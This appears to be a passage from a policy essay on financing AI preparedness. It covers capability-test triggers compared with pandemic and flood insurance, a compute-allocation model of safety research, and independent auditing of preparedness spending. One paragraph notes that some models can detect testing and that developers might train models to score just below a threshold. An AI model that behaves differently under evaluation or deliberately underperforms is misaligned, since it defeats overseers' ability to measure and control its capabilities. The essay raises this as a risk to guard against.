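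In 2017, the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which used a trigger for disease outbreaks. Investors bought bonds and lost their money if an outbreak met set conditions. When Ebola later killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the insurance did not pay because too few had died in a second country. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. The United Nations had better results in July 2020 with a trigger based on forecasts, which released $5.2 million for Bangladesh before floodwaters peaked. A capability test is more like a flood forecast than a death count, so using one as a trigger could release money before people are harmed.

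A threshold works only if the test behind it is reliable. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and a developer might train a model to score just below the threshold. Officials who want to save money could also delay the test. A government could reduce these risks by accepting several kinds of evidence, including real incidents, and by letting an independent laboratory decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

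Timing is a more basic problem. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable models and safety research. The model assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the company goes at full speed with 5 percent for safety. Gan compares two ways of giving safety more, both at the same cost to customers:

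| Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% after a capability milestone | 52.1% |

Under the best rule of this kind, the safety share falls at the milestone rather than rising, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. The 75 percent is an assumption, and a company's computing power is not a state budget, but the reasoning also applies to research, trained staff and emergency plans, all of which take years to build. A government should pay for those before the threshold and keep the reserve for things it can buy quickly, such as extra unemployment benefits or hired security teams.

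Gan's results are also fairly favorable to fixed shares. In ten of the 13 versions of safety research that Gan tested, a constant rule chosen without knowing how well the research worked came within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant rule on the same grid of options. The shortfall was much larger, up to 5.9 points in one of the main cases, when safety work might also make AI more capable. Those capability gains offset part of the spending on safety, so an informed regulator could have chosen a larger share. The share for dual-purpose work may therefore be the hardest to set in advance.

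### Independent audit

All of these arrangements depend on somebody checking where the money went. The European Union promised to spend at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the European Commission reported that it had spent €216 billion, or 20 percent. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) found that the Commission had overstated the total by at least €72 billion, because some of the spending had little to do with the climate. Abnett (2022) reported the corrected share as 13 percent.

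The auditors exposed the error, but their report appeared in May 2022, more than a year after the budget period ended. An annual audit of AI preparedness would let legislators correct a false label before they voted on the next budget. It would work best if the auditors agreed on the categories beforehand, including a separate one for dual-purpose spending.

Whoever appoints the reviewers can also influence what happens after a review. In 1996 Collins and a colleague at the Department of Energy commissioned an outside review of the genome ethics programme they oversaw. It recommended a national advisory committee on genetics policy and a narrower role for the working group that had clashed with Collins. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether this was a sensible reorganisation or a way to silence a critic. An auditor who reports to the legislature is less likely to be suspected of silencing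 critics.

Accurate accounts do not guarantee useful spending. A ministry could correctly record spending £50 million on hospital back-ups that nobody has ever tried to restore. The auditors would also need the power to test the results, for example through unannounced exercises at a few hospitals each year.
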